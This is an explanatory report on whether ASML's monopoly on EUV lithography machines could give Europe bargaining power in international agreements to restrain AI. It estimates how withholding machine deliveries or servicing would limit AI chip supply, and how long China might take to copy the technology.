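# ASML's lithography monopoly as European bargaining power in agreements to restrain AI

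## EUV machines, AI agreements and Europe's possible roles

ASML is a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which chip factories use to print circuits onto silicon. It began in 1984 as an offshoot of the electronics group Philips and had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, according to its *Strategic report* for that year. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips. With some Chinese exceptions, the chips that train and run the leading AI models come from factories that use EUV machines.

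Researchers have proposed international agreements to restrain AI, and many of the proposals would work by controlling the advanced chips made with ASML's machines. Europe trains few leading models, so such an agreement might mainly limit what it may build. The agreement might also depend on Europe's willingness to withhold ASML's machines. People who have studied the question disagree about whether that would earn Europe a part in running the agreement.

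### What a lithography machine does

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projection system. Light passes through or reflects off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Afterwards the factory develops the coating, etches the pattern into the material underneath, strips the coating off and begins the next layer. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps.

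A formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers the rest of the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger numerical apertures therefore print smaller features.

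The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nm as the feature size that 193 nm light made possible. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The EUV machines now common in factories have an aperture of 0.33, so λ/NA is about 41 nm. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* states a resolution of 13 nm for these machines, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. Their features are only about three times smaller than those of DUV immersion, although the wavelength is fourteen times shorter, because EUV optics have a much smaller aperture than immersion lenses. The newest EUV machines, with an aperture of 0.55, reach 8 nm.

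EUV light is also hard to make and direct. Inside the machine, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, as ZEISS explains, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum.

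DUV machines can print finer patterns than their resolution suggests through multiple patterning, in which the factory splits one dense layer among several masks and exposes it several times. Every extra exposure adds process steps and another chance of misalignment, whereas an EUV machine can often print the same layer in one exposure. The two methods overlap in the generations of chips they are used for. Chipmakers label these generations in nanometres, though the labels no longer measure anything on the chip. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, puts DUV immersion at the 40 nm to 7 nm generations and EUV at 5 nm and below, while ASML also lists 7 nm among the uses of its EUV machines.

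AI chips are made with advanced manufacturing processes because smaller transistors let a chip do more calculations for the same energy, and the extra cost of less efficient chips adds up in a data centre with tens of thousands of them. Even in these advanced chips, EUV machines print only the most intricate layers. DUV machines print the rest, so a factory for leading AI chips needs both.

### The firms in the chain

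Four companies come up constantly.

- Nvidia, in the United States, designs most AI chips; the Dutch institute Clingendael reports an estimated world market share as high as 84 percent.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, for Nvidia and others.
- ASML sells TSMC and its few rivals the EUV machines they print with.
- Zeiss, in Germany, is ASML's sole supplier of mirrors and lenses, and Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* notes that its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build.

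A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that has no ready substitute and through which a whole industry must pass. EUV lithography is among the best examples, but it is not the only chokepoint in the chip supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) identifies ASML as a particularly clear case but adds that one class of machine is of little use to a factory that lacks another essential class. American, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms dominate other stages. Europe can therefore halt chip production, but so can several others, some of which supply ASML.

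### Why proposals to restrain AI work through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version of the argument for governing AI through compute, the computing power used to train and run models. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, owners can deny others access to them, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Very few firms make these chips, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes thousands of them, in large data centres that use a lot of power and are hard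 to hide.

Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a full regime in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips so that only those data centres receive them. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer following chips through their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread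 one training run over many sites.

Inspectors can count the chips that leave a factory they know about. Control over ASML's lithography machines works a step earlier, by making it harder for anyone to build a secret factory.

Supporters of this approach admit that better algorithms could weaken it. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a dangerous model, controlling chips would achieve little, and controlling the machines used to make them even less. Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can then run it. Chip controls are therefore much better at preventing the creation of a dangerous model than at containing one that already exists.

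### Holders, restrained parties and enforcers

No agreement of this kind exists. The question about Europe assumes that it would divide states into two tiers, holders and restrained parties. The agreement would allow holders to keep and develop frontier AI, and most people who imagine such a deal have the United States and China in mind as holders. It would ask restrained parties to forgo frontier AI of their own.

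Proposed agreements differ in whether and how they would rank states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes one ceiling on training compute for all the NATO states and China. This creates no formal tiers, but the signatories would start from different positions, since Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would sort states by conduct, allowing only those that passed international checks on their AI safeguards to import advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have everyone stop, but the United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, which might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Tiers can therefore concern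 who may build, who may buy or who may decide, and a state could rank high on one of these and low on another.

The choice of negotiators is just as unsettled. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States and China agree on the terms with any other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing. On a literal reading, that describes Taiwan and South Korea better than the Netherlands, which builds the EUV machines but has no leading-edge chip factory.

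Tiers also cause resentment. Belfield expects critics to object, as they do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons, that the scheme unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds the same worry about AI "clubs" in the wider literature. It notes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American scheme for controlling atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

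On current figures, Europe would belong to the lower tier. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts the US share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters. It estimates that the EU's planned "gigafactories" and France's data centre projects would together provide around 2 percent of world compute. It names one frontier developer in the EU, the French company Mistral.

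Two other roles might be open to Europe. A supply-side enforcer upholds an agreement by refusing to supply something that violators need, or by setting conditions on its supply. In this case, that means lithography machines, their spare parts and their servicing. Holder-like status means having rights close to a holder's, such as a vote on the rules or guaranteed access to frontier models, without an independent frontier programme. Guaranteed access is valuable because access can otherwise be withdrawn. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 Washington made the American AI company Anthropic cut off users abroad from its strongest models, leaving Europeans without them for nearly three weeks.

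A state can enforce limits on AI in other countries while accepting limits on its own. Something similar has already happened inside the EU. In January 2025, while the Netherlands was keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China, the Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips to more than half of the EU's member states. President Trump later rescinded those limits. ASML is also a lead investor in Mistral, with a stake of about 11 percent, so an agreement that used ASML's machines to stop others from building frontier AI could also stop Mistral.

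### Two views of what the monopoly is worth

Some argue that the monopoly gives Europe a claim to a seat in negotiations over AI. China cannot make advanced AI chips in quantity without better lithography, and the Dutch government decides what ASML may ship there, so a reliable embargo requires Europe's cooperation. ECFR proposes that the EU use this position to trade lithography exports for compute or for access to frontier models developed elsewhere. Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* cites a small precedent, in which the chip controls that Washington announced in October 2022 came to cover etching technology, a largely American business, only after Dutch companies complained. Ghori, in *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, adds that America's most effective leverage over China depends on partners with their own interests,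 who may one day doubt that cooperating is worth what they give up.

The other view is that Europe has an asset that others control. Casteels observes that less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, that the light source in every EUV machine comes from San Diego, and that American law can apply to foreign products made with American technology. Blackman (2026), in *ASML's warning for Europe*, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thinks no single region holds enough of the supply chain to steer events just by deciding who gets chips. The most direct evidence comes from Dylan's interviews about the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which Washington pressed the Dutch to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China. None of the former American officials named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. This was a single negotiation, and the Dutch were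 resisting a demand rather than bargaining for a place in an agreement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the monopoly gives Europe bargaining power automatically.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a chokepoint with leverage, which is the ability to change another state's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. Dylan sets three conditions for leverage by a middle power, a state with real economic or technical weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. The larger power must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from a cut-off than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation long enough to matter. These conditions assume that the middle power acts as a single actor, which is true of the Netherlands but doubtful for Europe. They also leave open whether a refusal to supply would hamper the target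 state. For an AI agreement, a set of four tests is more complete.

1. Does withholding machines bite? Chip factories already own many of them, and about 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A refusal to sell more slows growth first and may leave existing output untouched.
2. For how long? ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing EUV. A state that cannot buy the machines has a strong reason to attempt the same, and it knows that the thing can be done.
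3. Who can order it? Export licensing is largely a national power under EU law, so "Europe" may in practice mean a ministry in The Hague. The Netherlands would bear most of the commercial loss, while any rights gained in return might go to the whole EU.
4. Who can override the order? The United States claims the power to forbid sales that the Dutch would allow. An enforcer needs to be able to refuse sales that others want, and a legal power to block exports does not by itself enable Washington to compel them.

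## How control of new machines limits the supply of AI chips

How much a refusal to sell machines would limit the supply of AI chips depends mostly on how much AI hardware one machine makes possible in a year and how many machines chipmakers already own. Neither is known exactly, but the available figures are good enough to show that halting deliveries would take more than a year to limit supply, and that halting servicing could work much faster.

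### From one machine to a gigawatt

AI companies usually measure data centres by electrical power, so the calculation ends in gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of AI chips. The capacity G that factories can produce in one year is:

G = M × s × r × u × 8,760 × c × p / e

- M is the number of EUV machines, and s is the share of their time that goes to AI chips.
- r is the number of wafers a machine exposes per hour, u is the fraction of the time it is running, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.
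- e is the number of EUV exposures behind one finished processor wafer. A wafer goes through an EUV machine once for every layer that needs it.
- c is the number of usable chips on the wafer, and p is the data-centre power each chip needs.

The chip analyst Patel supplied most of these values in a podcast interview in March 2026. They describe Rubin, a generation of chips that Nvidia planned to release late that year. One gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3 nm process, 6,000 from its 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of memory. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of them EUV, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, or about 36 for each 3 nm wafer. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

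75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 exposures per machine per year

2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. The same machines can make another gigawatt of chips the following year, and the year after that.

One gigawatt from 55,000 wafers is about 18 kilowatts per wafer, which is the product of c and p. Assuming a processor needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each wafer yields about nine usable processors. This looks low compared with the 30 or so that a flawless wafer would hold. An EUV machine exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, about 60 such areas fit on a wafer, and each of Nvidia's recent processors combines two pieces of silicon of nearly that size. Defects explain some of the gap, as do the other chips in the Rubin family, such as network switches, which also need 3 nm wafers. Patel may also have overestimated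 the number of wafers needed per gigawatt, in which case each machine supports more capacity than estimated.

The speed is even less certain. ASML rates its current standard EUV machine at 220 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. But that rating assumes a standard dose of light, and layers that need more take longer. Many machines in use are also older and slower; according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, volume production began in 2018 at 125 wafers an hour. At 220 wafers an hour, about 1.2 machines would be enough for a gigawatt. The public figures probably don't allow an estimate more precise than one to four machines per gigawatt per year.

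Even at Patel's slow speed, one machine supports nearly 0.3 GW of data centre capacity a year, or more than 140,000 processors at 2 kilowatts each. That is more than a large training run needs. A violator would still have to build a whole chip factory around the machine, but an embargo that let through a handful of machines would have failed in its main purpose. Patel estimates that 3.5 machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt data centre they make possible costs about $50 billion.

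### How many machines ASML makes and how many exist

Commentators' estimates of ASML's output range from about 40 to about 70 EUV machines a year, mainly because they cover different years. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists 44 machines for 2024 and 48 for 2025. Four of the 48 were the newest type, which has a larger aperture. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) gave its capacity for 2026 as around 65 standard machines. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines and then about 110.

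In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), the transcript of an interview on the third-quarter results, chief executive Christophe Fouquet expects to ship about 65 machines in 2026 and calls this an increase of more than 50 percent, but 65 is about 35 percent more than the 48 in the accounts. The figures may differ because the accounts record a machine when ASML books the revenue, which need not be the year it ships. Fouquet may also have left out the newest type.

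Patel forecast output of only a little above 100 machines a year by 2030. ASML's plans already exceed that but still fall short of demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML was looking for ways to go beyond its planned increase, and that some customers were asking to order for 2029 and 2030. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) expected TSMC to get 38 of 88 EUV machines in 2027 but to want about 45.

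As long as this queue lasts, an embargo on one country costs ASML little, because it can sell the withheld machines to the next buyers in line. The embargo also hardly changes the world's total supply of AI chips, since the capacity moves to other countries. Only a limit on all deliveries would hold down the total.

Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV machines are already in factories. ASML sold 92 in 2024 and 2025 combined, so about a third of them are nearly new. EUV machines are a small share of the equipment ASML services. ASML's *Customer Support* gives a total of more than 5,000 lithography machines of all types in customers' factories.

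At the 2026 rate, a year's deliveries of new EUV machines add roughly a quarter to the installed base, the machines already in factories.

### If deliveries stop

Suppose ASML stopped delivering EUV machines to everyone on 1 January 2027 but kept servicing those already installed. A cut-off aimed at one country would unfold in much the same way, on a scale that depends on the machines in that country.

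On the first day of a halt in deliveries, data centres would run as before, because their chips do not need ASML to keep working. Some machines would be stranded in ASML's clean rooms. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* gives the time to build and test one as 22 weeks, which ASML wants to cut to 15 or 16. At 65 machines a year, 20 to 27 would be unfinished at any moment.

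For the next six months, factories would finish wafers started before the cut-off, since a wafer can take that long to become chips. Machines delivered in 2026 would also still be coming into service. ASML takes each machine apart to ship it, then reassembles and tests it at the customer's site, which Patel says takes many months. Including the time to process the first wafers, the lag between delivery and finished chips is about a year. Production would therefore keep rising throughout 2027 despite the cut-off.

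Production would then level off without falling. By the start of 2029, it would be about 20 percent below what ASML's planned deliveries would have allowed, and by the start of 2030 about 36 percent below. The number of AI chips in the world would still grow every month.

If the number of lithography machines were frozen, the growth of AI computing power would depend on how much of the machines' time went to AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, assumes half. On that assumption, a fleet of about 340 machines could make nearly 50 GW of AI chips a year. The forecast expects Europe to have 2.3 GW of AI computing power at the end of 2026, around 5 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 46 GW. The frozen fleet could therefore double the world's AI computing power in about a year if nothing else limited production.

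Memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, currently limit the supply of AI chips, according to the forecast. Patel expects ASML to become the tightest constraint only in 2028 or 2029. Until then, losing a few EUV machines might reduce the supply of AI chips very little, though EUV capacity also partly limits memory production, since nearly half of the 2 million exposures per gigawatt are for wafers other than the 3 nm ones.

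Factories could also do several things to get more from the machines they have.

Chipmakers could move capacity from phones and personal computers to AI. Patel thinks little is left to move, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Yet Patel accepts that some EUV capacity still goes to consumer goods. Patel is predicting what the market will do, but a government that valued compute more than phones could order further shifts. If half of the machines' time still goes to other products, switching all of it to AI would double the output of AI chips, which would more than make up for the 2030 shortfall.

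Chipmakers could also add capacity by upgrading machines they already own, so an embargo that covered only new machines would still let them expand substantially. In 2025 ASML brought older machines in customers' factories up to the specification of its current model, which is 37 percent faster than the one before it. Upgrading 100 of the previous model therefore adds as much capacity as installing 37 more of them, without taking up extra floor space. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls this "pretty fast incremental capacity".

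Chip designs can improve without new lithography machines. Patel finds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 20 times the work of the older Hopper chips when both run the same Chinese models at the same speed for each user. TSMC makes both on the same generation of process, so the gain doesn't come from finer lithography. Even if the fleet of lithography machines were frozen, new designs could keep increasing the work done by each gigawatt of chips for years.

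Returning to older processes that don't need EUV, which Chinese factories use to make AI chips, looks less promising. Large models run across many chips at once; the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one over 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips and about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Older processes fit less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to travel over the slower links. Patel still thinks factories might return to older processes if compute became valuable enough.

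A freeze on new EUV machines would block some of the ways chipmakers could expand advanced production. TSMC is converting some of its 28 nm capacity to 3 nm, according to the analyst Lapedus quotes, but it cannot convert much without more EUV machines. *Could AI chip boom make ASML Europe's first trillion-dollar firm?* cites an analyst who sees memory makers shifting from DUV to EUV. In a freeze, they would have to stop that shift or compete with TSMC for machines.

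### If servicing, parts and software stop as well

The history of ASML's oldest machines suggests that its machines need the company's support to keep running for decades. Nearly all of the PAS 5500 machines, a line from the early 1990s, are still in use, but ASML has had a programme for about ten years to keep them going until at least 2035. Its engineers redesign electronics that nobody makes any more and try to recover the knowledge of retired colleagues. EUV machines are far more complicated, so they probably depend on ASML even more.

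More than 10,000 ASML employees provide customer support around the clock. *Our business strategy* describes the work of one of them, an EUV engineer in Arizona. He starts at seven with a report on faults from the past 12 hours and assigns the faults to colleagues inside the factory. He also studies data from machines that have stopped and plans maintenance for those still running. His team solves about 95 percent of problems locally and takes the rest to ASML's regional network. ASML also writes the software that corrects each exposure, and says its machines could not print the features of advanced chips without that software.

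Observers outside ASML agree that EUV machines depend on constant servicing. The machines need "a small army of technicians" and would stop working without them, according to Evertiq's *ASML*, an article about ASML's ability to disable machines remotely. Andrew Buss, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told The Register that the machines would not run for long without constant attention. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the laser for the EUV light source, reports that the laser is available more than 99 percent of the time. It handles standstills through a service network with quick access to spare parts.

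None of these sources estimates how fast a fleet of machines would decline if ASML stopped servicing it, and the value of the threat depends on that rate. Local engineers solve 95 percent of problems, which could mean either a fast or a slow decline. Those engineers work for ASML and would have to stop if ordered to, but many of them presumably live near the factories they serve, and a determined government could hire or pressure them. The factory's own staff would know some of the work. The owner of a large fleet could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. Custom mirrors and worn-out laser components would be harder to replace, as would the rare expertise needed for the other 5 percent of problems.

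The table below compares three cases, with a cut-off at the start of 2027. The figures are based on 275 machines at the start of 2026 (the middle of Patel's range), ASML's planned deliveries, a year's lag from delivery to chips, 3.5 machines per gigawatt and half of capacity going to AI. In the last column, an illustrative 3 percent of working machines fail for good every month, and machines that ASML had not finished installing never start.

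| Rate of AI chip production (GW a year) at the start of | Deliveries continue | Deliveries stop | Deliveries and servicing stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2028 | 49 | 49 | 27 |
| 2029 | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| 2030 | 76 | 49 | 13 |

If unserviced machines failed at a rate of 10 percent a month, production would fall by more than 70 percent in the first year. At 1 percent a month it would fall by about 11 percent, which a government might accept. Either way the effect would begin at once, whereas a halt in deliveries alone would change nothing for a year. Withdrawing service is therefore probably the stronger threat against any country that already has machines. It would also do more damage, because the same factories make chips for phones and computers.

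China has no EUV machines, so a servicing ban there could affect only its DUV machines. Patel says all of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment, could restrict servicing of these machines.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

So far the calculation has counted chips, but an agreement would aim to limit what AI models can do, and capabilities can grow faster than the supply of chips. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

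A training run of 10²⁶ operations does not take much hardware. Patel puts the speed of a Rubin processor at around 5,000 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. A developer that uses 40 percent of that speed and trains for 100 days needs about 5,800 processors. On Patel's figures, one EUV machine can do the exposures for 5,800 processors in about two weeks. No plausible restriction on new machines would make that number of processors scarce in a country that already has access to advanced chips.

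Algorithmic progress could also offset the freeze. By the start of 2030, a halt in deliveries of new machines would leave AI chip production at 49 GW a year instead of 76. The estimates Barnett cites for annual gains in algorithmic efficiency range from a factor of 3, which would make up that gap in about five months, to a factor of 60, which would do so in less than two.

The five months may be an underestimate of what the freeze achieves, because having fewer chips might also slow progress in algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying them out, and each trial uses chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

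How much a limit on new chips would slow AI research depends on whether progress in algorithms requires ever larger experiments, and the evidence on this is inconclusive. It may require them, because some methods prove useful only at large scale. In that case, research would slow within a few years if chip production levelled off. But a steady amount of compute may be enough for steady progress, and then the chips already in data centres could sustain research for as long as they last. In the years Kaplan describes, compute grew while algorithms improved, so those years cannot show how algorithms would progress if compute stopped growing.

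Under either assumption, a limit on machines restricts total AI work more reliably than it restricts the ability of the best model. It would reduce the number of experiments, competing companies and copies of a model that can run at once. These reductions are useful if the danger comes from AI systems working in very large numbers, or from AI that speeds up its own development. To address a danger that a single model could pose, an agreement would also need inspectors in existing data centres and a ceiling on training compute that falls as algorithms improve.

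A fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. The ceiling would have to drop to about 10²⁵ within two years to hold ability constant while efficiency triples every year. A training run of that size needs about 640 of the same processors and draws a little over a megawatt. Inspectors would find such a run much harder to spot than a chip factory, and refusing to sell lithography machines would not prevent it, because the processors already exist.

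## How long ASML's monopoly can last

Forecasts of when China will have an EUV machine producing chips range from 2028, the Chinese government's target, to after 2036. If the early dates are right, ASML's monopoly could stop mattering to China before states finish negotiating an AI agreement.

### Why EUV is hard to copy

An EUV light source has more than 450,000 components. Dylan finds that only one pair of firms can build it, Cymer (an ASML subsidiary in San Diego) and the laser-maker TRUMPF. Getting some EUV light out of molten tin is easier than building a useful source. In Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the analyst and former ASML engineer Jeff Koch says a useful source needs enough power, reliability and little contamination.

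Power matters because the mirrors waste most of the light. Each mirror is a stack of hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing of the layers makes these weak reflections add up. Even so, a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors, the share that remains is:

0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

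If each mirror reflected 60 percent of the light instead of about 70 percent, only 0.6 percent would remain after ten mirrors, and the light source would need almost five times the power to print at the same speed. A country with worse mirrors than ASML's would therefore need a more powerful light source or have to accept a much slower machine. Even Zeiss, which supplies ASML's mirrors, takes months to make them.

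A newcomer would have to recreate these suppliers as well as ASML. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese lithography companies, never brought an EUV machine to market despite their long experience. Tensions between the United States and Japan had kept them out of the American research consortium that gave ASML its licence in the 1990s.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Dylan gives the example of the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which engineers learn to replace only by doing it. A rival couldn't learn this from stolen blueprints, but it could hire engineers who know how.

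### China's prototype and the target dates

China has relied heavily on such engineers. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and some of them worked at the laboratory under false names. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography components. Some of the parts come from older ASML machines on the second-hand market, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer.

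When the report came out in December 2025, the prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The team had enlarged it to get more power, so it filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. Its main weakness was the optics, because the researchers had struggled to obtain any comparable to Zeiss's. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

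A first working chip can come long before factory production. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. The same 18-year interval would take China to 2043, but China should be faster because it is copying an existing machine with help from people who worked on the original. Koch calls the project technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

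Reporting in 2026 has mostly made the early dates look optimistic. In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a light source that produces just over 15 watts and has 90 percent Chinese components. The company needs another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's strongest industrial source produces 600 watts, and *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML has shown it can reach 1,000. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* had dismissed an earlier Chinese source as a version of 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. Reuters gave no output for the Shenzhen prototype, so it could be well ahead of both of the other Chinese sources.

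*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) gives the longest forecast, citing experts who doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon, notes that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results. Those motives apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which China kept secret. ASML has its own reasons to sound confident. In April 2025, at about the time the Shenzhen prototype began to work, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years".

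China is still behind ASML even in DUV, the older technology. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five have already been delivered to factories for testing. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five a year with 130 at ASML. China's flagship DUV machine also uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). If China still depends on German lenses for DUV, it is probably some way from making EUV mirrors, which are harder to make.

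### Advanced chips without EUV

China can make AI chips without EUV. SMIC, its leading chipmaker, prints them with DUV machines and then divides the pattern into finer lines. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor and worked out how SMIC had made its finest lines.

1. The factory prints a row of ridges, 128 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges.
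3. It removes the ridges. Two lines of film remain for each ridge, so the spacing is now 64 nm.
4. It repeats the process with those lines as the new ridges, which brings the spacing down to 32 nm.

SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre. That is slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV, but half the density of the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 138 million and then 164 million without EUV, though each step would cost more and leave less room for error.

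The extra steps lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* repeats older Financial Times figures that put SMIC's 7 nm yield at less than a third of TSMC's. SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for similar 7 nm and 5 nm products. An analyst at TechInsights expects significant yield problems with N+3 as well, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*.

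Low yield hits AI processors hardest because they are large. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of chips without one is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. If 30 percent of 665-square-millimetre chips work, about 48 percent of 400-square-millimetre chips would. Huawei made almost exactly this reduction in area between its 2025 and 2026 AI chips, and the research group Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The smaller pieces of silicon each have less computing power, so Huawei has to connect more of them.

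Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. The tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, rather than lithography. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of the processors will matter more. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes chips with the computing power of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s, a processor from 2022, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei could therefore reach half or more of Nvidia's current output in 2030 without EUV machines, although Nvidia will be far ahead by then.

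The monopoly is even less of a barrier to training a single large model. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 5,800 Rubin processors, equivalent to roughly 29,000 H100s. Huawei's output for 2026 equals 880,000 H100s, enough in theory for thirty such runs at once, but its chips are hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but the run failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Better software could remove that obstacle without any progress in lithography.

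### Rival methods outside China

No company outside China appears close to selling a complete alternative to ASML's EUV machines.

Nanoimprint, which Canon has worked on for years, presses a stamp into the wafer instead of projecting light. The stamps wear out because their features are so small. Dylan says this problem is still unsolved, and analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV for leading chips soon. It works better for less demanding chips. The Chinese company Prinano says it has used nanoimprint to make photonic chips, which process light, at a tenth of the cost of DUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*.

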